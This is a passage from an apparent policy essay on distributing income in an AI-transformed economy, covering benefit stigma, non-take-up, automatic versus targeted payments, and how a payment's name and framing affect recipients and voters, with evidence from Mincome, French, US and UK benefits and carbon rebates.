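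These accounts suggest that neither an income test nor unrestricted cash is enough to make receiving money shameful. Mincome had an income test and paid cash that people could spend as they liked for as long as the experiment lasted, and few participants reported embarrassment. An income test seems to shame people mainly when an official examines their lives, and much less when it resembles a tax return. This strengthens the case for entitlements, because a government could limit a payment to people below a certain income without treating them as Ruth's benefits office treats her.

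Several things weaken these results. Only about 65% of the adults enrolled at the time completed the survey, and residents who would have felt most ashamed may never have joined. There were only 40 welfare recipients, and they differed from the Mincome participants in ways that could affect shame. For example, single parents headed about half of their households, compared with 16% in Dauphin. Calnitsky tried to account for this by looking separately at Mincome participants who had been on welfare before. Their answers were mostly similar to those of other participants, but on some questions about hiding the payments they differed less from the welfare recipients.

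Dauphin also had two advantages that a permanent AI payment would lack. People could say they were taking part in an experiment, which they could not say for long in a national programme. They also knew the payments would end. Lasky-Fink and colleagues found that short programmes are less shameful than long ones, so the three-year limit may partly explain why people accepted Mincome.

Most importantly, Mincome supplemented wages in a town where most people could still expect to earn them. When Calnitsky looked at why participants refused welfare, the most common reason, given in 37% of answers, was that they would rather work or support themselves. Many accepted Mincome because they could keep their jobs and still think of themselves as self-sufficient. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how people would feel if the payment were their only income and no employer wanted them,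 which is when shame about needing help would matter most.

Calnitsky conjectures that an economy built on paid work may need some of this shame. If a guaranteed income removed the fear of poverty, employers would have less power over their workers, and the embarrassment of being out of work might be all that kept people in unpleasant jobs. On that view, a guaranteed income could not completely remove stigma while the economy still depended on people's labour. Transformative AI would end that dependence, but people who grew up judging each other by their jobs might keep doing so for a long time.

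## Whether the money reaches the people it is meant for

Economists use the term non-take-up when eligible people do not receive a benefit, usually because they do not claim it. Some are ashamed to claim, and others have never heard of the benefit or give up on the application. Dividends and ownership stakes have the same problem whenever people must apply for them.

### Three reasons for not claiming

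Castell, Gurgand and colleagues (2024), in *Take-up of Social Benefits*, combine the causes in one condition. A person applies for a benefit when

b + ε − c − s > 0

Here b is the benefit a person qualifies for, ε (epsilon) is her error in estimating it, c is the effort of applying and s is the stigma, all valued in money. Moffitt combined effort and stigma in a single term, φ, and assumed that people know what they are owed. Someone who has never heard of a benefit underestimates it by its full amount, so she will not apply no matter how simple the form is.

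Suppose Ruth qualifies for $1,000, and the paperwork and the shame are each as bad for her as losing $300. She should apply, because she would come out $400 ahead. If she wrongly expects only $500, she won't apply. A letter stating the right amount would change her mind, but so would a form that took half the effort, because she would then expect to come out $50 ahead ($500 − $150 − $300). So an easier form can bring in more claims even where ignorance is the bigger obstacle.

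Researchers try to separate the reasons people don't claim by choosing some at random and changing one thing for them, such as what they know about the amount or how much help they get with the form. This rarely separates the reasons completely, because a phone call to help with the form also informs and reassures people.

### How many people miss out

Nobody keeps a list of the people who would qualify if they applied. Statisticians therefore apply a programme's rules to households in a survey to see which ones qualify, then check official records to see which of those received the money.

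*Non-recours au RSA* (2026), by DREES, the statistics office of the French social affairs ministries, estimates how many eligible families don't receive France's minimum income, the RSA. In May 2026 the RSA paid a single person with no other income up to €652 a month. DREES matched a survey of about 35,000 households to monthly records of pay and benefits for late 2021. It found that about 940,000 eligible families, counting a single person as a family, were receiving the RSA, while 560,000, or 37% of those eligible, were not. Another 180,000 families were receiving it although DREES calculated that they were ineligible. If they were in fact eligible, the share missing out falls to 33%.

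Estimates of take-up also depend on the survey used. The earned income tax credit (EITC) tops up the pay of Americans on low incomes through their tax returns. The IRS, in *EITC participation rates by state*, puts its take-up for 2022 at 80.8% using one Census Bureau survey and 78% using another.

| Programme | Period | Share of those eligible who receive it | How statisticians measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
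| French minimum income (RSA) | Late 2021 | 63–67% | Household survey matched to monthly income records |
| French in-work benefit (prime d'activité) | Late 2021 | About 50% | Modelled eligibility compared with receipt |
| US earned income tax credit | 2022 | 78–81% | Census Bureau surveys matched to tax records |
| British Pension Credit | 2023/24 | 62% | Household survey matched to benefit records |
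| British Housing Benefit for pensioners | 2023/24 | 85% | Household survey matched to benefit records |

The French in-work figure comes from Gayet's *Non-recours à la prime d'activité* (2026), which estimates that France's poverty rate would fall by 0.7 percentage points if everyone received both French benefits in full. The British rates come from Age UK's *Can combining Pension Credit and Housing Benefit help tackle pensioner poverty*, which adds that households missing out on Pension Credit lost an average of £2,600 a year each. Britain has no official rate for Universal Credit, its main benefit for people of working age. The Department for Work and Pensions said in 2025 that it was still working out how to estimate who is entitled to it (*Background information and methodology for financial year ending 2024*).

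All of these benefits depend on income, but some people also do not collect benefits they have earned through contributions. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, cites an official 2022 estimate that 30% of people entitled to unemployment insurance do not receive it.

People are more likely to claim larger sums. The Tax Policy Center, in *Do all people eligible for the EITC participate?*, reports that almost 80% of eligible workers claim the US Earned Income Tax Credit and collect about 85% of the money available. Yet 41% of the French families missing out on the RSA, a minimum-income benefit, could have received at least €400 a month for each adult or equivalent. Many of them could rely on others for support, since 43% shared a home with another family and 21% lived rent-free with their parents. Once AI had replaced most wages, fewer people would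 have a working relative to support them, so more would probably claim.

The French families who missed out were better placed on average than those on the RSA. The main adult had a higher-education qualification in 30% of them, compared with 18% of recipient families, and 26% owned their home, compared with 9%. They were also less likely to have dealt with the benefits system, since 43% lived in a household that received housing benefit, compared with 76% of recipients. Shame or unfamiliarity with the offices could explain this pattern. Many may also have expected to need help only briefly, since 36% no longer qualified in the next quarter. Even so, 58% belonged to the poorest tenth of households.

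A bookkeeper who loses her job to AI may resemble these non-claimants, with qualifications, a home of her own and no experience of welfare offices. A scheme that relies on displaced workers applying could miss many of the people it was designed for.

### What letters and phone calls changed

For *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits* (2015), Saurabh Bhargava and Dayanand Manoli worked with the IRS, the American tax agency, to test letters about the EITC. They wrote to 35,050 people who had filed a tax return and seemed to qualify for the credit but had not responded to an earlier notice. To claim it, people only had to complete a short worksheet and post it back. Of those sent much the same notice again, 14% claimed. A shorter, clearer letter raised that to 23%, and also stating the amount they might receive raised it to 31%.

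Some letters tried to reduce shame by presenting the credit as a reward for long hours of work, or by mentioning that most eligible people claim it. Neither message increased claims, nor did a message that the form took little time. But the experiment is weak evidence about more stigmatised benefits. The EITC arrives as a tax refund, so there was probably little shame to remove, and one sentence in a letter can't change what other people think of claimants. The people in the study had also already filed a tax return, which is the hardest part of claiming. Castell and colleagues cite a later study in which similar messages to first-time tax filers had no effect.

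In *Take-up and Targeting* (2019), Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo compared telling people they probably qualify for a benefit with also helping them apply. They studied 30,000 older people in Pennsylvania who were not on food stamps but probably qualified, because they were already on Medicaid. One randomly chosen group received a letter saying they probably qualified. Another received the same letter and was offered help over the phone with the application, and a third group heard nothing.

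| What people received | Enrolled in food stamps within nine months |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6% |
| A letter | 11% |
| A letter and the offer of help | 18% |

Both ignorance and paperwork were therefore holding people back. The letter alone cost about $20 for each extra person enrolled, and the letter with help cost about $60. Even with help, 82% had not enrolled after nine months, and the people who enrolled because of the outreach were on average less poor and less ill than those who enrolled without it.

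Information alone had less effect in France. Castell and colleagues studied 40,000 job seekers who received small unemployment benefits or none, and emailed a randomly chosen group a link to an online calculator showing what they could claim. Of those emailed, 67% clicked the link and 18% completed the calculation straight away, but the email did not measurably increase take-up of benefits.

In a second experiment, the researchers invited half of 60,000 job seekers to a meeting or phone call with social services about 15 benefits. Only 21% of those invited took part. Within six months, 27% of the uninvited group had started receiving a new benefit, and the invited group was 7% more likely to have started one. If the whole increase came from the people who took part, the meeting or call made them 31% more likely to gain a benefit. It increased the number of people receiving benefits that the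 same office handled, but had no effect on health benefits, which required an application elsewhere. This suggests that help with the forms mattered more than information or reassurance.

Castell and colleagues estimate that attending would have raised take-up of income benefits by 19 percentage points among people who stayed away, compared with 7 points among those who came because of the invitation. Offers of help tend to miss the people who find offices hardest to deal with.

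Publicity can also increase claims. When the British government restricted winter fuel payments largely to pensioners on benefits such as Pension Credit, claims for that benefit rose sharply. They then fell by 34% in 2025/26 as public attention faded, according to Workplace Journal's *Pension Credit applications see sharp annual decline* (2026). Flanagan, in *Pension credit claims fall*, reports research by the Department for Work and Pensions in which many successful claimants had applied on the off chance and only then learned that they qualified.

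None of these experiments changed what probably causes most of the shame, such as the means test or the reputation of the people on a programme. They show that ignorance and effort deter people from claiming, but not how many more would claim a benefit that carried no stigma.

### Dividends and stakes that people must claim

Few people would be ashamed to claim a government deposit in their child's investment account, so the share left unclaimed is a rough measure of how many miss out only because they don't know about the money or find it too much effort to claim. Britain's Child Trust Funds went to children born between 2002 and early 2011. The state put in at least £250 and opened an account if the parents did not. About 3.8 million of these accounts have matured since 2020. *60 million children got Trump Accounts* (Paudel, 2026) reports from official figures that some 827,000 of them,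 or 22%, were still unclaimed in September 2026, holding £2,310 each on average. The children had accounts, but over 18 years families moved house and lost the letters about them.

Once the money is in an account, an ownership stake has an advantage over a monthly payment. An owner who loses track of the account can still collect the money, with any growth, after finding it, while someone who fails to claim the RSA for a year usually loses that year's money.

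Most children's Trump Accounts remain unclaimed. Families had opened 7 million accounts by late July 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *7 Million Trump Accounts Have Been Opened, Administration Says*), and on 1 October the Treasury finished opening them automatically for over 60 million more children. But a parent still has to download an app, prove their identity and claim the account before an eligible child can get the government's $1,000 (*Treasury Completes Automatic Enrollment for Trump Accounts*, 2026). A week after the Treasury finished, parents had claimed about 164,000 of the new accounts, less than 1%.

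By early December about 1.7 million children had received the $1,000, roughly a quarter of those eligible, according to a Wall Street Journal calculation in EconoTimes' *Trump Accounts* (2026). That share will probably rise, since parents claimed nearly a million accounts of all kinds in the five days to 1 December. Lack of awareness explains only part of the low uptake, since 55% of eligible parents in a September survey had heard of the accounts but only 5% had opened one.

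Money can also reach children without their parents having to claim it. The investor Michael Dell and his wife Susan paid $250 into each of almost 25 million of the same accounts without asking parents to do anything. Under Israel's savings plan for children, the parents of about a third of those born in 2023 never chose a fund, so the state put the money in a default one, and Paudel notes that it still arrived.

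Alaskans have to apply for their dividend every year. Nearly 600,000 people, about 81% of the population of roughly 740,000, were due to receive it in 2026. The take-up rate among eligible people must be higher, because newcomers and some prisoners do not qualify.

The American pandemic payments of 2020 came closer to an automatic dividend. The IRS sent up to $1,200 to each adult below an income limit, using tax returns and Social Security records to find them. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank, estimated that 12 million people risked missing the money because they appeared in neither set of records and would have to apply. About 9 million of them were on food stamps or Medicaid, so state governments already knew who they were. Some tax filers also missed out. In December 2024 the IRS sent $2.4 billion to about a million people who had not claimed the 2021 payment on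 their returns.

### A targeted $3,000 or an automatic $2,000

Suppose a government can offer $3,000 a year to poor adults who apply, or send $2,000 to every adult automatically. If 64% of eligible adults claim the targeted payment, about the French rate for the RSA, they receive $1,920 on average:

0.64 × $3,000 = $1,920

The automatic payment gives eligible people $80 more on average than the targeted scheme, although each payment is a third smaller. The targeted scheme also leaves 36 in every 100 eligible people with nothing. The two would give the same average amount if take-up of the targeted scheme were 67%. At the EITC's take-up of 78%, the targeted scheme would give eligible people $2,340 on average, more than the automatic payment.

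Cost favours targeting. If a tenth of adults are eligible, the totals per adult in the whole population are:

| | Targeted $3,000 | Automatic $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average received by an eligible adult | $1,920 | $2,000 |
| Cost per adult in the population | $192 | $2,000 |
| Cost after taxing $2,000 back from everyone who is not poor | $192 | $200 |

The last row shows that most of the $2,000 need not be a real cost. If the other nine tenths each paid $2,000 more in tax, the state would recover $1,800 per adult. The state would then check incomes through tax returns, which nearly everyone files anyway, so poor people would not have to ask for help. But it would have to raise far more tax, which may discourage some work and investment, and some voters would notice the tax more than the payment.

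Targeting also saves less as more people lose their wages. If AI left nine tenths of adults eligible, the targeted scheme would cost $1,728 per adult, not much less than the automatic payment. Officials would also have to check the incomes of nearly every adult.

### What automatic payment requires

The automatic payment does better in this example only if it reaches more than 96% of poor adults, because 0.96 × $2,000 is also $1,920. To reach that many, the state needs an up-to-date register of who is alive and lives in the country, and a way to pay each of them. Some countries keep a population register, but the United States has none and relied on tax and benefit records to send its pandemic payments. Those records are least complete for the people who most need the money, such as homeless people and people whose incomes are too low to require a tax return.

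Many people also lack a bank account. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, found that 4.2% of households had none in 2023. The government can send them cheques or prepaid cards, but in 2020 some recipients mistook their cards for junk mail and threw them away.

Requiring proof of residence excludes others. Alaska's residence rule shuts out recent arrivals, and a national scheme would have to decide whether to include immigrants without papers. Someone hiding from a violent partner may not want her address on any register. People like these would need to be able to apply in person to an official who could accept other evidence.

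An automatic payment based on another benefit also misses everyone who never claimed that benefit. Scotland pays winter heating money automatically to people on certain low-income benefits (Scottish Government, *Take-up Rates of Scottish Benefits*, 2025). If only people on Pension Credit got such a payment, and take-up matched the British rate, 38% of the pensioners entitled to Pension Credit would receive neither.

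A fully automatic means-tested payment would need much more information than an equal one. Since April 2025, France has used employers' and agencies' monthly records to fill in the income forms of people on the RSA. Minutes of the finance committee of the Assemblée nationale report that recipients confirm 96% of these forms. This spares them paperwork but does not reach anyone who has never applied. If the state paid everyone whose records suggest that they qualify, it would make mistakes. In the DREES study, the calculation classed 16% of the families receiving the RSA as ineligible. Some may have been overpaid, and for others the records were probably wrong about who lived together or what they had earned. An equal dividend avoids those errors because it does not depend on income or household.

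## Whether the name and the reason matter

People don't have to claim an automatic payment, but the government still has to name it and give a reason for it. Framing means the name, reason and story attached to a payment, as distinct from its amount and rules. Changing the framing costs very little, so if Ruth would feel less ashamed of a "dividend" than of "relief", the government could spare her some shame at little expense. If voters would also rather fund a dividend, the payment would be safer from cuts. Researchers have mostly studied recipients and voters separately, and wording has had different effects on each group.

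### The same cash with three messages

Aid programmes tend to describe people by what they lack. Of the 30 largest cash programmes in Africa, 97% have mission statements that stress recipients' vulnerability or low position, according to FinDev Gateway's *Beyond "The Poor"* (2024).

In July 2017 the psychologist Catherine Thomas, the economist Nicholas Otis and colleagues tested the effects of such language. They gave 565 residents of two poor settlements in Nairobi 400 Kenyan shillings each, about two days' wages, and randomly varied the accompanying message. A few weeks after the payments, Abraham et al. (2017) registered the design in *More Than Money*, which gives the full wording of the messages.

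| Message | People who heard it | Stated goal | Example of what the money might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty alleviation | 189 | Reduce financial hardship among the poor | Pay rent or debts, buy food |
| Individual empowerment | 174 | Help individuals create a better future for themselves | Start a business, take a training course |
| Community empowerment | 202 | Help people support those they care about | Create jobs for others, teach children |

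Each participant heard the message twice. The researchers then reinforced it by asking the first group about their current needs and the other two about their goals. They measured self-efficacy, meaning people's confidence in their own abilities, and how much stigma people felt about receiving the money. Each person also chose two short videos from a list of six, two of which taught business skills and four of which were entertainment.

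Both empowerment messages left people more confident and more hopeful of moving up in society than the poverty message did. Only the community message also reduced stigma and led significantly more people to choose the business videos. In Stanford News' *'Poverty alleviation' and 'needy?'* (2020), Thomas explains that people in crowded, poor neighbourhoods can do well only if those around them also do well. The trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.30 SD or more, so it may have missed a smaller reduction in stigma from the individual message.

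All three groups received the same sum under the same rules, so the messages, with the questions that followed them, must have caused the differences. But every group received a message, so the experiment cannot show whether talk of poverty made people feel worse than no message would have, or whether talk of empowerment made them feel better. The researchers also measured people's feelings within minutes of a small, one-off gift, whereas someone who lived on a payment for 20 years would have time to form her own opinion of it.

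Thomas and Otis's team asked small groups of recipients to predict which message would best motivate people in their community, rather than assuming that the community message would work everywhere. These forecasts ranked the messages more accurately than participants' own ratings or small pilot experiments did. Later work in rural Niger supports this caution. *How Culturally Wise Psychological Interventions Help Reduce Poverty*, by Thomas, Premand and colleagues, describes field experiments there on programmes to strengthen women's agency. Programmes that promoted social harmony, respect and collective progress did more for women's economic advancement than Western-style ones built on individual ambition, according to the Alumni Association of the University of Michigan's *Fighting Poverty May Require Cultural Wisdom, Not Just Cash* (2025). Because the experiments tested whole programmes,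 they are weaker evidence about the effect of a name or a letter. Even so, a fund that paid people in every country, as Yelizarova proposes, might need different explanations in Niamey and New York.

Charities often use the language of need because they expect it to raise more money. Thomas and her colleagues showed the three descriptions to 1,400 potential donors in an online study, and the wording made no difference to how much they were willing to give. Taxpayers may react differently because, unlike donors, they have to pay.

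### Emails and postcards about rent

A government's wording appears mostly in letters and emails inviting people to apply. During the Covid-19 pandemic, American cities received more federal money for tenants behind on their rent than they could easily hand out. Lasky-Fink and Linos (2023), in *Improving delivery of the social safety net*, used this to test whether less shaming language would bring in more applicants.

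The first experiment was in Austin, Texas, where the city emailed information about rental assistance to 54,544 addresses. Half received a plain version. The other half received a version explaining that struggling to pay the rent was nobody's fault and that many residents needed help because of the pandemic. It also presented the programme as a way for all eligible residents to get the assistance they deserved, and said less about selection. Of those who received the new version, 2.7% clicked through to the application website, compared with 2.0% of the others. The city could not tell how many of them went on to apply.

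The second trial, in Denver, did track whether people applied. It covered 62,529 addresses, including a group that received no postcard. Only one of the three charities that ran the scheme reliably recorded applicants' requests for a form, so the first row of the table covers about 25,000 households.

| Per 10,000 households | No postcard | Plain postcard | Postcard with destigmatising words |
|---|---|---|---|
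| Requested an application | 91 | 138 | 163 |
| Submitted an application | 53 | 66 | 73 |

The plain postcard clearly increased requests, by about half. The destigmatising words added another 25 requests per 10,000 households, but that difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 9 fewer to 58 more). The words also added 7 submitted applications per 10,000 (from 7 fewer to 21 more). Lasky-Fink (2023), in *Essays on Participation in the Social Safety Net*, notes that the trial was too small to detect a gain of that size reliably. The plain postcard's effect on submitted applications, 13 per 10,000, was also uncertain. Only households that received the destigmatising postcard submitted significantly more applications than households that received nothing.

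By April 2021, the plain postcard had led to 19 more households per 10,000 receiving money, and the destigmatising postcard had led to 23 more. Most of the increase came from people learning that the programme existed.

In two online experiments with 1,258 low-income Americans, people who read the destigmatising postcard expected to feel less ashamed of taking part, which suggests how the new wording could help. Their opinion of the programme did not change, and neither did their sense of how society regards its recipients.

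Kinder wording may matter more to groups that face more contempt. Among Denver applicants whose race was known, Black residents made up 5% of those who received no postcard, 17% of those who received the plain one and 26% of those who received the destigmatising one. Only about a third of applicants gave their race, so the numbers are small, and Lasky-Fink treats the pattern as a question for further research.

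Her work on landlords shows how hard it can be to change other people's attitudes. A tenant cannot use an American housing voucher until a landlord accepts it. In a survey of 1,088 landlords in Minneapolis, the stigma attached to voucher holders appeared to put landlords off more than inspections and delays did. She then sent outreach designed to reduce these barriers to 13,419 randomly selected landlords, but it had no significant effect on their interest in the programme.

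### Larger trials found little more

Later, larger trials have not shown that better wording adds much. In one, Lasky-Fink contacted 275,977 Californian college students who probably qualified for food stamps. A simpler message raised the application rate by 0.2 percentage points, or 7%, compared with the state's usual one. Further changes meant to reduce the psychological burden of applying had no additional effect. Sending a postcard as well as an email nearly doubled applications compared with an email alone.

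Linos, Lasky-Fink and colleagues (2025) then ran four field experiments on claims for the Child Tax Credit and pandemic payments, reported in *Interventions to Bolster Benefits Take-Up*. The experiments covered 542,804 cases in California, many of them households with no income in the previous year, which the tax authorities could easily miss. Simple messages raised take-up by 0.14 to 2 percentage points, a large relative increase because very few of these households would have claimed otherwise. Each dollar spent on the messages brought in at least $50 in benefits, and in some cases over $8,000. Refined wording and more precise targeting added very little. More intensive personal outreach cost more than the extra benefits it produced.

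Tax credits and pandemic payments carry less shame than rent assistance, so kinder wording may have less effect on whether people claim them. That would also explain why letters meant to reduce the stigma of the earned income tax credit brought in no extra claims. It does not explain the result for the students, since food stamps are among the more stigmatised American benefits. Across these trials, telling people about a benefit reliably increases claims, and the choice of words has at most a small effect.

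A programme's name can still affect whether people want to learn about it. Lasky-Fink cites a 2009 study by Diane Schanzenbach, in which people were about 30% more likely to want to learn about food stamps when the programme was called a "benefit transfer". Nobody knows how many went on to claim food stamps.

### Correcting beliefs about contempt

Ruth may overestimate how harshly her neighbours judge her. UCLA Anderson Review's *Research on Food Assistance Attitudes Shows People Overestimate Stigma Around Welfare* describes research led by Alice Lee-Yoon, in which nearly 600 people rated attitudes towards those eligible for food stamps on scales from 1 to 7. Some rated their own attitudes, while others guessed those of either their fellow participants or the general public. People rated their own disdain at 1.95 on average, while the average guess was 2.76 for fellow participants and 3.05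 for the public.

Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, where most people privately hold one view but wrongly believe that most others hold a different one. Some of the gap may just be politeness, because people admit to disdain more easily when they attribute it to somebody else.

The team then recruited about 1,300 people for a second experiment, some of whom read an article reporting that the public felt fairly positive about food stamps. These readers perceived less stigma than people who read nothing, and their willingness to apply, if they ever needed to, rose from 5.62 to 5.98 on a 7-point scale.

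When the team repeated the test with nearly 1,600 Californians who qualified for food stamps but were not enrolled, the article again reduced the contempt they expected from others, but this time it did not make them more willing to apply. They may have been more concerned about the paperwork, or about their own shame, which the article did not address. Lasky-Fink and colleagues' survey gives some support to the shame explanation, because expected shame predicted willingness to apply much better than expected contempt did.

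### Voters and the word "welfare"

Wording appears to have a much larger effect on voters, at least in polls about spending. The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, asks whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on various problems. Since the 1980s it has asked one random part of its sample about "welfare" and another about "assistance to the poor". Tom Smith, who directed the survey, compared the answers in *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter* (1987) and found that support for spending more was on average about 40 percentage points higher for "assistance to the poor" than for "welfare".

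This is one of the largest wording effects in opinion research, but the two phrases may not describe the same thing. Gregory Huber and Celia Paris (2013) asked Americans which programmes they thought each phrase covered. People were about twice as likely to include soup kitchens, homeless shelters and food banks under "assistance to the poor" as under "welfare". Some of the 40 points therefore reflects a different idea of what the money buys. Renaming a cash benefit would not change what it provides, and voters would eventually notice, so a government may gain less support from a better name than the 40 points suggest.

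Still, "welfare" also brings to mind a certain kind of recipient, and voters who look down on recipients tend to want less spending and stricter rules. Lasky-Fink and colleagues tested what best explains people's tolerance of hurdles such as work requirements. Their model explained only about a quarter of the variation between people. Of that quarter, societal stigma accounted for about 60% and political ideology for 24%.

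An experiment in Uganda suggests that voters respond to the reason given for a payment when the payment is consistent with that reason. The Ugandan government lets refugees work and move freely, and it spends 30% of foreign aid for refugees on Ugandans. In *Can Redistribution Change Policy Views?*, Baseler, Ginn and colleagues (2024) gave randomly chosen Ugandans cash grants labelled as aid shared from the refugee response. The grants substantially changed recipients' views on refugee policy, and the change lasted at least two years. An AI payment labelled as the public's share of AI profits might similarly build support for AI. AI companies would welcome that, but it would worry people who want voters to judge AI on its risks.

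### Which reason people prefer for sharing AI wealth

In a 2026 survey, the Collective Intelligence Project and the Windfall Trust asked 1,041 people why AI's benefits should be shared. Participants chose between reasons that lead to different kinds of payment.

| Reason for sharing | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| AI is built on shared human knowledge | 46% |
| People should be compensated for lost jobs | 32% |
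| AI was trained on people's personal data without consent | 13% |

The first reason, which underlies the case for an equal dividend, led in every income group. Compensation for lost jobs came first in two regions, Europe, by 41% to 39%, and more decisively the Middle East and North Africa, where 50% chose it. Few participants thought of themselves as unpaid data workers, which is a problem for politicians who promise "royalty checks".

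The result does not show that a dividend justified by shared knowledge would win a vote. The question assumed that AI's benefits should be shared and did not mention who would pay. The researchers also did not test whether the reason people heard affected their support for a scheme, as an experiment with randomly assigned messages could have done. The participants were mostly young internet users and do not represent the voters of any country.

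Their views on how to spend the money also fit poorly with an equal dividend. If the budget were limited, 55% would give more to fewer people in genuine need. Asked about regions, 64% would serve the poorest first, even if AI had not caused their poverty. Someone who believed that AI wealth was a common inheritance should, strictly speaking, want every heir to get the same. But the 46% who chose shared knowledge and the 55% who preferred to concentrate the money could be almost entirely different people, and the published figures do not show how many held both views.

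The claim that a guaranteed income would "breed laziness, corruption, and decadence" also divided people sharply, with agreement ranging from 10% among Buddhist participants to 75% in Indonesia. Arguments for it based on freedom, dignity and security were less divisive, although fewer people preferred a guaranteed income overall. Supporters of a dividend might therefore do better to talk about security than to rebut the charge of laziness, which few people in some places believe.

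### Free services for the community, cash from the fund

The survey's answers on services and cash look contradictory, since 57% of participants wanted free public services for their own community but 67% wanted a global AI fund to send cash straight to people.

If the same participants answered both questions, at least 24% must have given both popular answers, since 57% and 67% add up to 124%. The two answers can be consistent, because the questions are about different things. The first is about what people want to have, and a cash payment cannot easily provide a clinic or a school. The second is about how money should get from a distant institution to a village or a suburb. Someone can want a clinic and still doubt that a grant to the ministry of health would produce one.

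The survey offers some evidence that such doubts were common. Corruption in the distribution of money was the most common concern about an AI wealth fund, named by 49% of participants, while 32% named government interference. Participants also preferred to limit politicians' role in the fund. Once it reached global scale, 69% wanted a large representative council to run it, but only 11% wanted governments to appoint the members. Another 48% thought members should be chosen mainly for their expertise, and 34% preferred elections.

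The organisation's own explanation is distrust, which fits these answers, but the survey did not test it directly. A test would ask the same people how a trusted national government should deliver the money, or how a global fund with a good record of building clinics should spend it. If distrust is the cause, the public could support a well-governed fund spending much of its money on services, but if people prefer cash from any remote body, they would still want cash.

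Poll results on the three models can therefore depend on which institution the question names. Strong support for direct payments from an AI fund may reflect suspicion of the alternative, and a question about "public services" may leave out who would run them.

### Carbon rebates as a real test

Little is at stake in surveys and messages, so it helps to look at countries that taxed companies or fuels and sent everyone a share of the money, as Canada and Switzerland did with charges on carbon pollution.

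In April 2019 the Canadian government introduced a charge on fuels in provinces that had no adequate carbon pricing scheme of their own. It returned about 90% of the money to households in those provinces. Payments depended on the province and household size, so a family that burned less fuel still received the full amount. In 2024/25 a family of four in Ontario received C$1,120, in quarterly instalments of C$280.

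Many of these families came out ahead. The charge that year was about 17.6 cents on each litre of petrol. A family that bought 50 litres a week would pay:

50 × $0.176 × 52 ≈ $458 a year

Heating an ordinary house with natural gas might add about $350, bringing the total to roughly $800, against a rebate of $1,120, before counting any effect on the price of other goods. But the family saw the higher price every week at the petrol station and received the rebate by bank deposit four times a year.

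Canada's carbon rebate was even less visible in its first few years, because households received it through their annual tax returns until the government moved to quarterly deposits in 2022. Its original name, the Climate Action Incentive, did not refer to a carbon charge or a refund. In 2024 the government renamed it the Canada Carbon Rebate and pressed banks to label the deposits clearly.

Switzerland pays its rebate in a form that people can easily overlook. It has charged a levy on heating fuels since 2008 and returns about two thirds of the money to residents and businesses. Every resident gets the same amount, recently about 60 francs a year, as a deduction from their compulsory health insurance premium. That takes about five francs a month off a premium that can be several hundred francs.

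Matto Mildenberger, Erick Lachapelle and colleagues studied both schemes in *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support for carbon pricing* (2022). They surveyed the same Canadians five times, before and after the charge began, and also surveyed a large sample of Swiss residents. In both countries, many people did not know about the rebate, and people substantially underestimated its size. The researchers told randomly chosen participants the true amount for their household. This raised support for the charge modestly in Switzerland, but in Canada it did not help and may have reduced support, especially among Conservative voters. In both countries, party loyalties explained people's views of the rebate better than what they stood to gain.

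The study ended before Canada renamed the rebate and began the quarterly deposits, so it cannot show whether these changes made the rebate more popular. Neither change kept the rebate in place. The Conservative opposition campaigned for years to "axe the tax", while high inflation made visible price rises unpopular. In March 2025, in one of his first acts as prime minister, the Liberal Mark Carney set the consumer charge to zero from 1 April. Households received their last rebate in April. His own party had introduced the policy, and most households that lost the rebate had probably been getting back more than they paid in the charge.

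Switzerland's carbon levy has survived even though few people notice its rebate, although 51.6% of voters rejected a stricter carbon law in June 2021. An obscure payment tied to an obscure charge may therefore last longer than a prominent one tied to a charge people resent.

An AI dividend would differ from these schemes in who appears to pay. Canadian drivers paid the carbon charge themselves, whereas a tax on AI companies or a public shareholding would reach most voters only indirectly, through prices or share values. Alaskans pay no visible charge for their dividend, and they notice the dividend enough that its size is an election issue. Both points favour an AI dividend over a carbon rebate. But companies paying an AI tax could spend far more than drivers on a campaign against it, and they could tell voters, perhaps truthfully, that the tax made AI services more expensive.

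The carbon schemes also show why it is risky to pay people through a system that serves another purpose. If a government paid the dividend as a deduction from electricity bills or a line in a tax return, recipients might never connect it with AI. If they didn't, the dividend could not make them feel like part-owners, as supporters of dividends and stakes hope it would.

### New names for old rules

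Congress has renamed the two best-known American programmes for poor people. In 2008 it changed the name of food stamps to the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program and kept similar eligibility rules. The programme is still heavily stigmatised, and most people still use the old name. In 1996 Congress replaced the main cash benefit, Aid to Families with Dependent Children, with Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), adding work requirements and a five-year limit on federal aid. Three decades later, TANF is one of the two most stigmatised programmes that Lasky-Fink and colleagues studied. Neither case is a controlled test, because nobody knows how people would have felt about the programmes under their old names. But a new name alone does not seem to change a programme's reputation for long.

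The evidence that eligibility rules affect stigma is firmer than the evidence for wording. In randomised comparisons by Lasky-Fink and colleagues, changing who qualifies changed every kind of stigma. They estimate that a programme open to all low-income families, including working ones, would be about 10% less likely to be stigmatised than one open only to very poor families with children. The destigmatising postcards reduced only the shame that readers expected to feel themselves.

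Names can also mislead voters about the rules. In *Universal Basic Income*, Berger Gonzalez and Bidadanure (2020) explain that "guaranteed income" in the United States, unlike "universal basic income", usually means a payment to people below an income limit, though sometimes a generous one. In Europe, a guaranteed minimum income often goes to poor households that have to work or train in return. Andrew Yang's "Freedom Dividend", from his 2020 presidential campaign, was a universal basic income for adults. Berger Gonzalez and Bidadanure think it is good that local pilots choose their own names, since each name reflects the values behind the pilot. For the national policy they recommend a single name, because several names leave people unsure whether a payment is universal, individual and unconditional.

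By that standard, Bores's "AI dividend" is a poor name for a payment that starts only when people lose work, because people who hear "dividend" may think of Alaska and expect a cheque every year.

Ruth's benefits office could also raise false expectations if it renamed her payment a citizen's dividend and changed nothing else. The letter announcing the new name might briefly make her feel a little better, and it could help her a great deal if she learned from it about a benefit she hadn't known of. But she would still have to prove in spring that she was poor. If the office had also told her that the money was hers by right, as everyone's equal share, she would have good reason to ask why she could lose it because of her brother's wages.

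## Whether income without a job preserves agency

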